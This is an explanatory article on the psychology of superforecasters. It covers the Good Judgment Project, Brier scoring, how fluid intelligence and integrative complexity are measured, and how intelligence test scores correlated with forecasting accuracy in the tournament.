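# Fluid intelligence, integrative complexity and forecasting accuracy: the evidence on superforecasters' traits

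## Forecasting tournaments, accuracy scores and superforecasters

A superforecaster is a person whose probability estimates for political and economic events rank at the top of a large forecasting competition. The term comes from the Good Judgment Project (GJP), a university team led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock. The team recruited thousands of volunteers and won a tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. Psychologists have since tried to explain why some of those volunteers forecast better than others year after year. Two of the explanations they have tested are fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems by reasoning rather than from acquired knowledge, and integrative complexity, the degree to which a person's reasoning includes several perspectives and connects them.

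Testing either explanation requires a measure of accuracy, which ordinary political commentary doesn't provide. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) that "might happen" can mean a probability of 0.1 or 0.9, depending on context, and that forecasters who seem to be wrong can always say the event almost happened or will still happen. A forecasting tournament removes most of this leeway. The organizers fix dates and definitions in advance, many people give numerical probabilities for the same events, and everyone gets a score once the outcomes are known.

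### IARPA's tournament

Tetlock had done something similar for a 2005 book, collecting about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, who often failed to beat simple statistical models. But he had to promise the experts anonymity to get them to take part, and there were no public winners or losers, so they had little reason to do their best.

IARPA's call for proposals, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) Program* (June 2010), explains that many events that matter to national security have too few data for a statistical forecast, so governments have to rely on human judgment. Earlier research had found that a mathematical average of many independent judgments beats both single experts and groups of experts who deliberate. IARPA wanted to improve on the plain average by giving some forecasters more weight, based on their past performance, their cognitive style or anything else that predicted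 accuracy. The program therefore included a search for the traits of good forecasters from the start, and one of its first-year goals was to find "correlates of forecasting accuracy".

(The GJP researchers tell the story slightly differently. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, present the tournament as a response to a National Academy of Sciences report of 2011. The National Research Council, in *Learning and Evaluation* (2011), did argue that analysts can't keep improving without systematic assessment and feedback. But IARPA's call was already out by then.)

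Five research groups competed, each recruiting its own forecasters and choosing how to combine their estimates. IARPA picked the questions and required the combined forecasts to beat the simple average of a control group's forecasts by 20% in the first year, 35% in the second and 50% in the third. According to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, IARPA stopped funding every group except the Good Judgment Project after the second year.

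One question was whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between January 9 and April 1, 2012. Others were whether Moody's would downgrade Greece's sovereign debt by the end of November 2011, and whether Bashar al-Assad would remain president of Syria through January 31, 2012. In a question about a "significant" outbreak of H5N1 bird flu in China, "significant" meant at least 20 infections and five casualties. Most questions had two possible answers, though some had up to five. Questions stayed open for an average of 109 days, and forecasters could revise their estimates as often as they liked until a question closed.

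The GJP recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. They needed at least a bachelor's degree, and most were American men. They could choose which questions to answer, but had to answer at least 25 in a season to receive a small payment, which did not depend on accuracy. They competed for a place on a leaderboard. The GJP also ran experiments inside the tournament, randomly assigning people to receive probability training or no training, and to work alone or in teams.

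### The Brier score

IARPA's tournament used the Brier score, which is the sum of squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened. Each outcome counts as 1 if it occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 75% chance of happening and so a 25% chance of not happening. If it happens, the score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125. If it doesn't, the score is (0 − 0.75)² + (1 − 0.25)² = 1.125. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 2, the worst possible.

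| Stated probability of the event | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 75% | 0.125 | 1.125 |
| 90% | 0.02 | 1.62 |
| 100% | 0 | 2 |

Because the differences are squared, confident mistakes raise the score far more than timid ones. The rule is also "strictly proper", meaning that forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting the probability they believe. If someone believes an event has probability p but reports q, their expected score is 2[(q − p)² + p(1 − p)]. The first term is zero only when q equals p. A forecaster who believes 75% should expect a score of 0.375 for reporting it, 0.42 for exaggerating to 90% and 0.5 for claiming certainty. The second term is the same whatever the forecaster reports, and it is largest when p is 50%.

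A person who assigned equal probability to every possible answer on each GJP question would have scored 0.53. The 743 forecasters whom Mellers, Stone and colleagues analyzed averaged 0.30, which is much better than guessing. However, these scores aren't a fair basis for comparing individual forecasters.

### Why scores need standardizing

Forecasters chose their own questions, and some questions were much harder than others. One question from September 2011 asked whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at roughly 20%, about the historical rate for a period of that length, and sensibly lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On December 11, a Chinese fisherman caught working illegally in South Korean waters stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Mellers,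 Ungar and colleagues (2014) report in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* that trained teams averaged 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Anyone who had skipped the question avoided a terrible score, regardless of skill.

Standardizing adjusts for question difficulty by comparing each person only with others who answered the same question. The standardized Brier score is the person's score minus the average score on that question, divided by the standard deviation of the scores on that question (roughly, the typical distance from the average). Suppose Ana answers an easy question, gives 80% to an event that happens, and scores 0.08. The average on that question is 0.06 and the standard deviation is 0.04, so her standardized score is +0.5, somewhat worse than her peers. Ben gives 50% to a surprising event that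 happens, and scores 0.50. The average on his question is 0.90 and the standard deviation is 0.40, so his standardized score is −1. Ana's raw score looks about six times as good as Ben's, but Ben did better relative to the people who answered the same question.

Standardizing removes the advantage of picking easy questions. It probably doesn't remove the advantage of picking questions on which one happens to know more than the competition, and the GJP encouraged exactly that. On the leaderboard, a person who skipped a question received the average score of others in the same experimental group, so it made sense to answer only when one expected to beat that average. The researchers left these filled-in scores out of their analyses, but the choices behind them remain in the data. A standardized score is also only relative: being half a standard deviation better than a strong field is a different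 achievement from being half a standard deviation better than a weak one. (How to weight forecasts made at different times is a further complication, and it matters when comparing effect sizes across studies.)

### Reading correlations and reliabilities

Most of the evidence about forecasters' traits consists of correlations. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two measures move together in a group of people. If a trait correlates 0.20 with accuracy, people one standard deviation above average on the trait are, on average, 0.20 standard deviations better at forecasting. If the trait and accuracy were unrelated, the person with more of the trait in a randomly drawn pair would be the better forecaster 50% of the time. With a correlation of 0.20 this rises to about 56%, and with 0.50 to about 67%, assuming both measures follow bell curves.

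Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance (the standard deviation squared) in one measure that goes along with the other. A correlation of 0.20 therefore corresponds to 4% of the variance. The usual name for this share, "variance explained", is misleading because a correlation alone doesn't establish that the trait causes anything. Working in a GJP team correlated 0.30 with accuracy and training in probability correlated 0.17, which correspond to 9% and about 3% of the variance. The researchers have grounds to infer that teams and training affected accuracy because they assigned people to them at random, which can't be done with intelligence.

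Reliability is how consistently a test measures whatever it measures, on a scale from 0 to 1. It can be read as the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between people, so a reliability of 0.5 means that the other half of the variance is noise. Noise weakens observed correlations. The expected observed correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. With a test of reliability 0.5 and an accuracy score of reliability 0.88, a true correlation of 0.30 would show up as about 0.20. A weak correlation can therefore come from a weak relationship or an unreliable test, and researchers need to know the reliability to tell which.

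A lower Brier score means better accuracy, so a trait that helps forecasters correlates negatively with the score. Many studies report the negative figure, such as the −0.30 for teams in the original tables. From here on, a positive correlation means that more of the trait goes with better accuracy, whatever sign the source uses.

### Skill or luck

Some scholars of politics have held, roughly, that the world is too unpredictable for a good forecast to be more than a lucky match between events and what the forecaster already believed. If accuracy were mostly luck, a person's results on one set of questions should barely predict their results on another, and looking for mental traits that explain accuracy would be pointless.

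The GJP data strongly suggest the opposite. Mellers, Stone and colleagues treated each forecasting question as a test item and computed Cronbach's alpha, a standard estimate of a test's reliability based on how well its parts agree. It came to 0.88, so about 12% of the variance in overall scores was noise. Forecasters who did well on one kind of question also tended to do well on others, whether the researchers sorted questions by format, region or how long they stayed open.

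The same researchers then ran a more intuitive check. After the first 25 questions had closed, of which forecasters had answered about 15 each, they picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters and followed both groups through the remaining questions, up to the 199th. If luck had separated the groups, the gap should have closed almost at once. Instead, it lasted the full two years, averaging 0.54 in standardized Brier score. That is just over half the typical spread of scores on a single question, but nearly twice the standard deviation of people's overall averages, which was 0.29.

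Stable differences in accuracy can come from people's circumstances as well as their traits. People in teams were steadily more accurate partly because they were in teams, and this raises alpha. But team membership and training together correspond to only about 12% of the variance, so most of the stable differences must come from elsewhere, including, perhaps, steady differences in effort. A fixed habit can also look like skill if it happens to suit the period. Someone who always predicts that nothing will change will score consistently well over two quiet years. The consistency across regions and types of question makes this less worrying, though I don't think it rules it out.

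Estimates of how consistent forecasters' accuracy is vary with the method. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reviews several. One analysis of 515 GJP forecasters split each person's questions at random into two halves of about 21, and scores on the two halves correlated 0.75. By the usual formula, 2r/(1 + r), this implies a reliability of about 0.86 for the full set, close to the 0.88 above. Leaderboard ranks were less consistent, correlating 0.37 between the second and third seasons and 0.44 between the third and fourth. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives a correlation of 0.65 between accuracy in one year and the next, across all GJP forecasters.

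IARPA's follow-up tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition (HFC) of 2018 and 2019, used volunteers and paid workers from the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk (Beger and Ward 2018, *Assessing Amazon Turker and automated machine forecasts in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition*). The correlation between forecasters' accuracy on two sets of questions was 0.36 in a sample recruited openly on the web and 0.54 among Mechanical Turk workers. These figures are well above zero, so the skill looks real, but a single season's ranking is a fairly noisy measure of it.

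### How the GJP chose its superforecasters

At the end of the first season, the GJP took the five best performers from each of its 12 experimental groups and put these 60 people into five elite teams of 12. They are usually described as "the top 2%", although 60 of the 2,246 people who started the year is closer to 3%. The GJP repeated this selection after later seasons. It chose people only by their rank at the end of the season, not by test results or credentials. Ranks were based on Brier scores or, for people who traded contracts on events in a prediction market, on earnings.

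Tetlock and colleagues asked experts beforehand whether top forecasters would stay accurate if they were put in teams together. Some expected them to drift back toward the average or become overconfident because of their new title. Others expected talent and stimulating company to keep them on top, and the results supported this second group. On questions open for at least a month, superforecasters in the second season averaged a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.25 for forecasts made in the first week, against 0.40 for ordinary teams that the Good Judgment Project had trained in probability. In the last week the figures were 0.07 and 0.16. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues found no regression toward the mean, and *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* extends the finding to a second year.

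The superforecasters lost none of their lead in the second year, which is surprising. Even when a skill is real, the winners of any one season will have had some luck, and luck doesn't carry over. With a year-to-year correlation of 0.65, a group picked for its first-year scores should lose about a third of its lead the next year. Something must therefore have made the superforecasters better after their selection. The elite teams and greater effort are obvious candidates. Superforecasters made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question and answered 95 questions, against 1.6 and 61 for members of regular teams. The title "superforecaster" may also have helped. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledged that they didn't know how well these people would have done without the label, or how well ordinary forecasters would have done with it.

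The superforecasters' later scores therefore reflect both what they brought to the tournament and what the GJP gave them. Partly for this reason, Mellers, Stone and colleagues excluded them from their main analysis of traits and accuracy, but report that including them did not change the results. The correlations in that analysis describe differences among the other 743 forecasters, most of whom never joined an elite team.

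## How fluid intelligence and integrative complexity are measured

Fluid intelligence scores come from tests with right and wrong answers. For integrative complexity, trained coders or computer programs rate how a person reasons in something they have written or said. It's hard to fake a higher fluid intelligence score, but people can more easily influence their integrative complexity score by trying to sound balanced.

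### Fluid, crystallized and general intelligence

The psychologist Raymond Cattell proposed in the 1940s that fluid intelligence is separate from crystallized intelligence, which is what a person has already learned, such as vocabulary, facts and practiced skills. Fluid intelligence tends to peak in early adulthood, while crystallized intelligence keeps growing for decades. A forecaster might use crystallized intelligence to recall how the Syrian army recruits its officers, and mostly fluid intelligence to work out what that implies for a question about the next three months.

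People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and general intelligence, or *g*, is the statistical factor the tests share. A test's "*g* loading" is its correlation with that factor. According to *g factor (psychometrics)* on Kris Yotam's wiki, loadings average about 0.60, and Raven's matrices, the standard test of fluid intelligence, have one of the highest, at around 0.80. Raven's scores therefore share about 64% of their variance (0.80 squared) with *g*. Vocabulary tests also load highly, even though they require almost no reasoning on the spot. So if Raven's scores predict forecasting accuracy, that could reflect general intelligence rather than fluid reasoning in particular. Researchers can only separate the two by giving the same people both fluid reasoning tests and tests like vocabulary.

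### Matrices, number series, reflection and numeracy

In Raven's matrices, each item is a grid of shapes with the last cell missing, and the test-taker picks the missing piece from several options. In a simple item, the top row of a three-by-three grid holds a circle with one dot, a square with two dots and a triangle with three. The middle row holds a square with one dot, a triangle with two and a circle with three. The bottom row holds a triangle with one dot, a circle with two, and an empty cell. Every row has one of each shape, and the dots increase from left to right, so the answer is a square with three dots. Harder items combine more rules. Because the test requires no words, numbers or facts, psychologists treat it as close to a pure measure of fluid intelligence.

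Number series items work similarly. For example, the series 2, 5, 11, 23 continues with 47, because each number is double the previous one plus one. Noticing that the gaps double (3, 6, 12) gives the same answer. The hard part is finding the rule, but people who are quick with numbers have some advantage.

The Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) is a set of three short word problems by Shane Frederick. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the question is how much the ball costs. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20, so the ball must cost 5 cents. The arithmetic is easy, and the test is meant to measure whether people stop to check an answer that feels right.

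*Good judgment*, a review for a talent program by Yagudin, Grilo and Leech (2023), reports correlations of 0.31 to 0.61 between the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) and IQ measures. It also describes a 2011 study in which Toplak and colleagues gave people problems designed to trigger common errors of judgment. The CRT accounted for a further 11.2% of the variance in performance after the researchers controlled for IQ, executive function (roughly, control over attention and impulses) and thinking dispositions. This suggests that the CRT measures something extra, and carefulness is the obvious candidate. But those controls don't include numerical skill, so some of the extra could be arithmetic.

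The CRT has two practical weaknesses. With three items a person can only score 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the reliability is about 0.6, so about 40% of the variance is noise. And about half of new participants have already seen the problems, which turns a test of reflection into a test of memory. Later versions add items or replace the arithmetic with verbal puzzles. For example, if you overtake the runner in second place, what place are you in? (Second, not first.)

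Numeracy tests measure how well people handle percentages, proportions and chance. In a typical easy item, people convert a 1 in 1,000 chance of a side effect into a percentage (0.1%). Harder items involve several steps of probability. People learn most of these skills at school, so numeracy is the furthest of the four from pure fluid intelligence, although people with more fluid intelligence probably learn them more easily. It is also the closest to what forecasters do when they estimate the probability of an event. Researchers who study forecasters often combine several of these tests into one score and call it fluid intelligence, but a score that includes the CRT and numeracy partly measures schooling and care.

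### From a personality theory to a way of coding text

Integrative complexity started as a theory of personality. In 1961 Harvey, Hunt and Schroder proposed that people develop through four stages of increasingly complex thinking, and that a child's upbringing could leave them stuck at an early one. Schroder, Driver and Streufert replaced the stages with a continuum in 1967. In their main test, people finished sentences such as "When I am criticized..." or "Rules...", added at least one more sentence, and received a score from 1 to 7 for the structure of their answer. One flaw of the test, acknowledged in *Conceptual/integrative complexity* (Suedfeld, Tetlock and Streufert, 1992), was that most scores in most studies fell between 1 and 2.

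In 1976 Peter Suedfeld and Dennis Rank applied the same scale to the words of revolutionary leaders. Researchers could now score almost any connected text, from diplomatic notes to private letters, without having people sit a test. Suedfeld and Philip Tetlock then used the scale to study international crises. They found that leaders' complexity scores fell between the opening and the climax of the crises that led to the First World War and the Korean War, but held steady or rose in crises that ended peacefully. Tetlock later brought the measure to the GJP and the study of forecasters.

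### The seven-point scale

Coders look for differentiation and integration. Differentiation means that the writer recognizes more than one legitimate perspective on an issue, or more than one dimension of it. Integration means that the writer connects these perspectives or dimensions, so it requires differentiation. The levels below follow *The conceptual/integrative complexity scoring manual* by Baker-Brown, Ballard and colleagues (1992), in which the even-numbered levels are transitional.

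| Score | What the coder finds in the text |
|---|---|
| 1 | One perspective, without qualification |
| 2 | One perspective, with a hint that others or exceptions exist |
| 3 | At least two distinct perspectives, unconnected |
| 4 | At least two perspectives, with a connection only implied |
| 5 | An explicit connection between the perspectives |
| 6 | Explicit connections, with an overarching principle only implied |
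| 7 | A general principle that explains how the connections work |

Tetlock, Peterson and Berry (1993), in *Flattering and Unflattering Personality Portraits of Integratively Simple and Complex Managers*, list three common forms a connection can take: explaining why reasonable people see the same event differently, recognizing that the effect of one thing depends on another, and weighing how much of one value to give up for another.

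The three rationales below (a rationale is the written reasoning that a forecaster gives with a forecast) are invented illustrations. All three answer the tournament's question about Assad staying in power through January 2012, as someone might have answered it in late 2011. The first is one-sided:

> I'm 100% sure Assad will stay. The army is loyal to him, the opposition has no heavy weapons, and he has put down every protest so far.

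A coder first looks for a second perspective. The writer gives three reasons, but they all support the same opinion, so they don't count as differentiation. Next, the coder looks for any qualification, such as "unless the army splits", which would raise the score to 2. There is none, so the score is 1.

The second rationale has two sides:

> No senior commander has defected, which suggests that Assad can hold on. On the other hand, the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt both fell within weeks of the first protests, and sanctions are draining Syria's treasury. My forecast is 90%.

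The writer takes both the case for survival and the case for collapse seriously, so the score is at least 3. It stays at 3 because the writer doesn't explain how the army's loyalty bears on the lessons of Tunisia and Egypt, or how the arguments add up to 90%. Ten more arguments on each side wouldn't raise it. The *Complexity Scoring Guidelines*, the University of British Columbia's answer key for trainee coders, warn against rewarding a large number of differentiations.

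In the third rationale, the writer connects the arguments:

> Whether sanctions threaten Assad depends on the army. While the government can still pay its officers, a shrinking treasury mostly hurts civilians. If the pay stops, the officers could stop being loyal, and then the protests become dangerous too. The money should last past January, so I put the chance that he stays in power through January at 85%.

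The writer again describes one force that protects Assad and another that threatens him, but also explains how the effect of one depends on the other. Because this connection is explicit, the passage scores 5. A 7 would need a general principle, such as a theory of when armies abandon autocrats that also accounted for Tunisia and Egypt.

Assad was still president when the question closed, so the forecast with the one-sided rationale gets a perfect Brier score of 0, compared with 0.02 for the two-sided one and 0.045 for the connected one. A single outcome is very little evidence about which way of reasoning works better over many questions. But coders score the structure of the reasoning, so a badly structured rationale can accompany an excellent forecast.

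People qualify to score structure after a workshop of up to two weeks, once their scores agree with an expert's 85% of the time or correlate with them at 0.85. Even experts make mistakes. One practice paragraph in the UBC key was scored 3 for years, until the score was changed to 4 at a workshop in May 2000 because of the paragraph's last sentence. The scores also only rank passages by complexity. The step from 3 to 4 may not be as large as the step from 2 to 3, although researchers routinely average the scores as if the steps were equal.

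### Dialectical and elaborative complexity

The one-sided rationale scores 1 because its reasons are only a list. Someone could also defend a single conclusion in a complex way:

> The officers have two separate reasons to stay loyal to Assad. Many belong to his Alawite minority and fear revenge if he falls, and many have grown rich under him. These reasons reinforce each other, because the richest officers are the most likely targets of revenge.

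The two ties here are distinct and developed enough to count as separate dimensions, and the writer connects them, so the passage could earn a 5 although it contains no argument against its conclusion. Researchers call this elaborative complexity. Dialectical complexity comes from weighing competing perspectives, as in the rationale about sanctions. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues associate dialectical complexity with more "howevers" and elaborative complexity with more "moreovers".

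According to work by the psychologist Lucian Gideon Conway and colleagues, people who write with more dialectical complexity hold less confident and less extreme views, while people who write with more elaborative complexity hold more confident and more extreme ones. Forecasters of political events are more often overconfident than underconfident, so one would expect dialectical complexity to help them and elaborative complexity not to. An overall score from 1 to 7 combines the two, so it could hide a relationship with accuracy.

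### Scoring by computer

Human coding is too slow for hundreds of thousands of rationales. The usual substitute is AutoIC, a program that Conway and colleagues introduced in 2014, which gives separate scores for integrative, dialectical and elaborative complexity (University of Montana, *Automated Integrative Complexity*). It searches each paragraph for more than 3,500 words, word roots and phrases. A paragraph starts at 1 and gains points for each match, depending on how reliably the phrase signals complexity. "On the other hand" is worth 2 points, so the two-sided rationale above would reach 3 on that phrase alone. Differentiation words can't raise a paragraph above 3, and a higher score requires words that signal integration, such as "proportional to". The rationale about sanctions contains an integrated argument but few stock phrases, so AutoIC can easily underrate it.

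AutoIC's developers report that its scores correlate with those of expert human coders at an average of 0.82 for whole documents, but only 0.46 for single paragraphs. Later studies found paragraph correlations of 0.46 to 0.53. The paragraph figure is the relevant one for a single forecast because rationales are short. The median length was 35 words among the 55,463 GJP rationales that Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) analyzed in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*. A correlation of 0.46 means that the program's scores share about 21% of their variance with the experts' scores. Averaging a forecaster's scores over many rationales removes much of the random error but not the effect of writing habits, so a forecaster who constantly writes "however" will get a high average whatever the quality of the argument.

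Robertson, Aiello and Quercia (2019), in *The Language of Dialogue Is Complex*, criticize AutoIC for counting words when the scale is about how people express ideas, not which words they use. They also object that it produces fractional scores, which the scoring manual doesn't allow for. They trained their own classifier, partly on grammatical features, and it matched the official scores on a 30-paragraph coding test better than earlier automated methods did, by almost 25% on the standard measure (F1). However, AutoIC's errors were smaller on average (a mean squared error of 1.33 against 1.80). In their training texts, AutoIC correctly identified only 5 of 37 paragraphs with a score of 4 and 1 of 20 with a score of 5.

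AutoIC's developers responded with their own test, comparing passages from famous works of philosophy with transcripts of Donald Trump's 2016 debates. AutoIC scored the philosophy higher in all 153 comparisons, while the rival classifier did so in 51. This shows that AutoIC measures something real. But distinguishing philosophy from a televised debate is far easier than distinguishing one forecaster's 35 words from another's, and there is much less evidence that AutoIC can do the latter.

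Unlike a dictionary, a language model can take the meaning of a passage into account. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, rate each rationale on 60 reasoning patterns, including dialectical and elaborative reasoning. A rating of 0 meant no evidence of the pattern, 1 meant some and 2 meant clear evidence, so the ratings are not scores on the seven-point scale. Rating all the rationales cost about $400. Across the 60 patterns, the ratings correlated 0.65 with those of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They were sensitive to the setup, and only 59.6% stayed the same when GPT-4o rated each pattern in a separate request. The two models may also share the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't show that trained coders would agree with them.

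### Trait, state or self-presentation

Schroder and his colleagues thought complexity was a lasting trait. Suedfeld and Tetlock mostly study it as a state, meaning the level at which someone reasons in a particular situation. Suedfeld (2010), in *The cognitive processing of politics and politicians*, therefore calls the trait conceptual complexity and the state integrative complexity.

Robert E. Lee, the Confederate general, is the best-known example of someone whose integrative complexity had a usual level but dropped well below it under extreme pressure. Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock (2003), in *Assessing Integrative Complexity at a Distance*, report that his complexity was high for most of his adult life but fell from 4.60 at Antietam to 1.50 at Spotsylvania as the war turned against him. It recovered right after he decided to surrender. Time pressure, fatigue and information overload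 also lower scores, while a conflict between two values that a person cares about raises them.

Tetlock, Peterson and Berry had 131 MBA students write stories about six pictures. Students' integrative complexity scores on any two stories correlated only 0.18 to 0.40, but the average over all six had a reliability of 0.71. So people differ in their usual level of complexity, and measuring it takes several texts. When people take the sentence completion test twice, their scores correlate in the 0.80s and 0.90s if the sentences concern the same area of life, but only in the 0.40s to 0.70s if the areas vary, so someone who reasons in a complex way about Middle Eastern politics may not do so about central banks.

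A third possibility is that complexity is partly self-presentation. People who expect to justify their views to others write in a more complex way, and researchers disagree about whether they also think differently. Canadian prime ministers' prepared speeches were no more complex on average than their spontaneous ones, which is some evidence that complexity isn't only self-presentation, though even a spontaneous speech has an audience. This could also affect measurements in forecasting tournaments, since many GJP forecasters wrote rationales for teammates to read.

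If integrative complexity is a trait, a tournament organizer could pick good forecasters from a few old writing samples. If it's mainly a state, the organizer would do better to give people time and a reason to think. If it's mostly self-presentation, getting people to write in a more balanced way won't improve their forecasts.

### Questionnaires about thinking styles

Several other concepts resemble integrative complexity, but researchers measure them with self-report questionnaires. Actively open-minded thinking is the willingness to consider evidence against one's own views. The seven-item questionnaire used with superforecasters covers matters such as whether people should revise their beliefs in response to new evidence. Need for closure is the desire for a definite answer and a dislike of ambiguity, and people rate how well statements about things like uncertain situations describe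 them. In his 2005 book on expert predictions, Tetlock distinguished hedgehogs, who interpret everything through one big idea, from foxes, who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories. He placed the experts between these two poles mainly by their answers to a questionnaire about how they think.

Questionnaire measures of how fox-like someone is may not agree closely with coded integrative complexity, even though a fox should write two-sided rationales. Suedfeld, Tetlock and Streufert describe the correlations of complexity with dogmatism and authoritarianism, which are measured by related questionnaires, as low. Someone can sincerely endorse open-mindedness and then write a one-sided rationale. A result for one of these questionnaires is therefore weak evidence about coded complexity, and vice versa.

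### How complexity relates to intelligence

The MBA study gives some evidence that integrative complexity is distinct from intelligence. Complexity correlated 0.08 with verbal scores and 0.10 with quantitative scores on the GMAT, the business school admission test, which correlates highly with other ability tests. Neither correlation differs significantly from zero, but with 131 people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.25. MBA students are also admitted partly on their GMAT scores, so they differ less in ability than most people do, which weakens any correlation.

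Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock report that integrative complexity correlates modestly with several mental abilities, including fluid and crystallized intelligence, in studies of university students, whose range of ability is narrow. They describe the correlation with intelligence as moderate in the broader set of early studies and say that it varies with the sample and the IQ test. Tetlock, Peterson and Berry think people need a minimum level of intelligence to produce complex reasoning, but that above this level other factors determine whether they do. That would explain why the correlation nearly vanishes among students who are all well above average.

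GJP forecasters had at least a bachelor's degree, so they probably resemble these students more than the general population. Fluid intelligence and complexity are therefore likely to be largely separate among forecasters, and each could predict accuracy without the other. But the students had to write stories about pictures and finish sentences. Forecasting rationales are often full of numbers and dates, and may reflect intelligence more clearly.

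## Intelligence tests taken before the Good Judgment tournament

Volunteers for the Good Judgment Project (GJP) had to take about two hours of tests of intelligence, thinking style and political knowledge before they could forecast. Mellers, Stone and colleagues compared the test scores of 743 volunteers with the accuracy of their more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 questions over two years. More intelligent people forecast better, but the correlation between the combined intelligence tests and accuracy was weak, at 0.22. The number of times people forecast each question had a correlation of 0.49 with accuracy. The two results are connected because more intelligent people also revised their forecasts more often.

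### The tests and the people who took them

The GJP measured intelligence with 12 puzzles from Raven's matrices, the three-item Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), a four-item extension of the CRT, and three numeracy questions. One item in the extension states that all flowers have petals and that roses have petals, and asks whether it follows that roses are flowers. (It doesn't, because things other than flowers could have petals.)

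Mellers, Stone and colleagues had a reason to expect each skill to help. A forecaster judging whether an African leader will fall from power has to find similar cases in history and the pattern they share. Cognitive control, which they measured with the CRT, helps people distrust the first answer that comes to mind. A numerate person asked whether Brent crude oil will exceed $115 by a certain date will realize that the answer depends on how far the price is from $115 and how often it moves that far in the time left.

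The GJP tested political knowledge with 35 true-false items for the first season and 50 for the second. For example, people had to judge whether Azerbaijan and Armenia had formally settled their border dispute. The GJP measured thinking style with questionnaires on actively open-minded thinking and need for closure, and by asking people whether they were more like hedgehogs or foxes when making predictions.

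The 743 forecasters were a select group. Of the 1,593 people who started out giving probabilities in the first year (others traded in a prediction market), the researchers kept only those who took part in both years and made at least 30 forecasts. Their average Raven's score was 8.56 out of 12, about 0.6 standard deviations above the average of 7.07 in a sample of first-year students at the University of Toronto. On the CRT, they averaged 2.10 out of 3, almost the same as students at MIT (2.18). Intelligence varies less in such a select group than in the general population, which weakens any correlation with accuracy.

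### What went with accuracy

The table gives the correlation of each measure with the standardized Brier score, stated so that a positive number means better accuracy.

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy | Reliability of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Raven's matrices | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Extended Cognitive Reflection Test | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| Numeracy | 0.09 | 0.11 |
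| Intelligence tests combined | 0.22 | |
| Political knowledge, first and second year | 0.18 and 0.20 | 0.53 and 0.64 |
| Political knowledge tests combined | 0.22 | |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Being more of a fox than a hedgehog | 0.09 | |
| Low need for closure | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| Probability training | 0.17 | |
| Working in a team | 0.30 | |
| Deliberation time (second year only) | 0.30 | |
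| Belief updating (forecasts per question) | 0.49 | |

Raven's matrices alone predicted forecasting accuracy slightly better than all the intelligence tests combined. Tetlock and colleagues remark that defenders and critics of general intelligence could have bet on the Raven's result before the tournament, and they say the defenders are slightly ahead so far. A critic could reply that a correlation of 0.23 leaves about 95% of the variance in accuracy unexplained, although some of that is due to noise in the test and the selection of the sample.

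The numeracy result is almost no evidence that numerical skill doesn't matter. The three questions were too easy to distinguish forecasters well, with 93%, 92% and 86% of people answering them correctly. The scores had a reliability of 0.11, so they were mostly noise. If that figure is taken literally, correcting for the noise raises the correlation from 0.09 to about 0.27, the same as the corrected correlation for Raven's. A correction this large is very rough, but a harder numeracy test might well have predicted accuracy about as well as Raven's did.

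Political knowledge mattered about as much as intelligence, and it was nearly a separate matter. Raven's scores correlated only 0.05 and 0.08 with the two knowledge tests. This is surprising, since knowledge and reasoning usually go together, but the knowledge tests were fairly noisy and everyone in the sample was well educated. (Mellers, Stone and colleagues also write that test scores correlated 0.59 with forecasting accuracy. That is a mistake. In their own table of correlations, 0.59 is the figure for the two knowledge tests with each other.)

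Comparing these numbers with the ones for teams and training takes some care, because a forecaster either was in a team or wasn't, while intelligence comes in degrees. If half the forecasters are in teams, a correlation of 0.30 means that the average team member is about 0.6 standard deviations more accurate than the average person working alone. The correlation of 0.17 for training likewise means a gap of about 0.35. For intelligence, a correlation of 0.22 means that two people one standard deviation apart on the tests differ in accuracy by 0.22 standard deviations, on average. Their intelligence would have to differ by about 1.6 standard deviations to match the gap in accuracy between trained and untrained people.

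Mellers, Stone and colleagues also calculated multiple correlations, which are correlations between people's actual accuracy and the best prediction of it from several measures at once.

| Measures used | Multiple correlation | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Traits (intelligence, knowledge, open-mindedness) | 0.31 | 10% |
| Teams and training | 0.34 | 12% |
| Traits, teams and training | 0.45 | 20% |
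| Updating and deliberation time | 0.54 | 29% |
| Teams, training, updating and deliberation time | 0.58 | 34% |
| All of the above | 0.64 | 41% |

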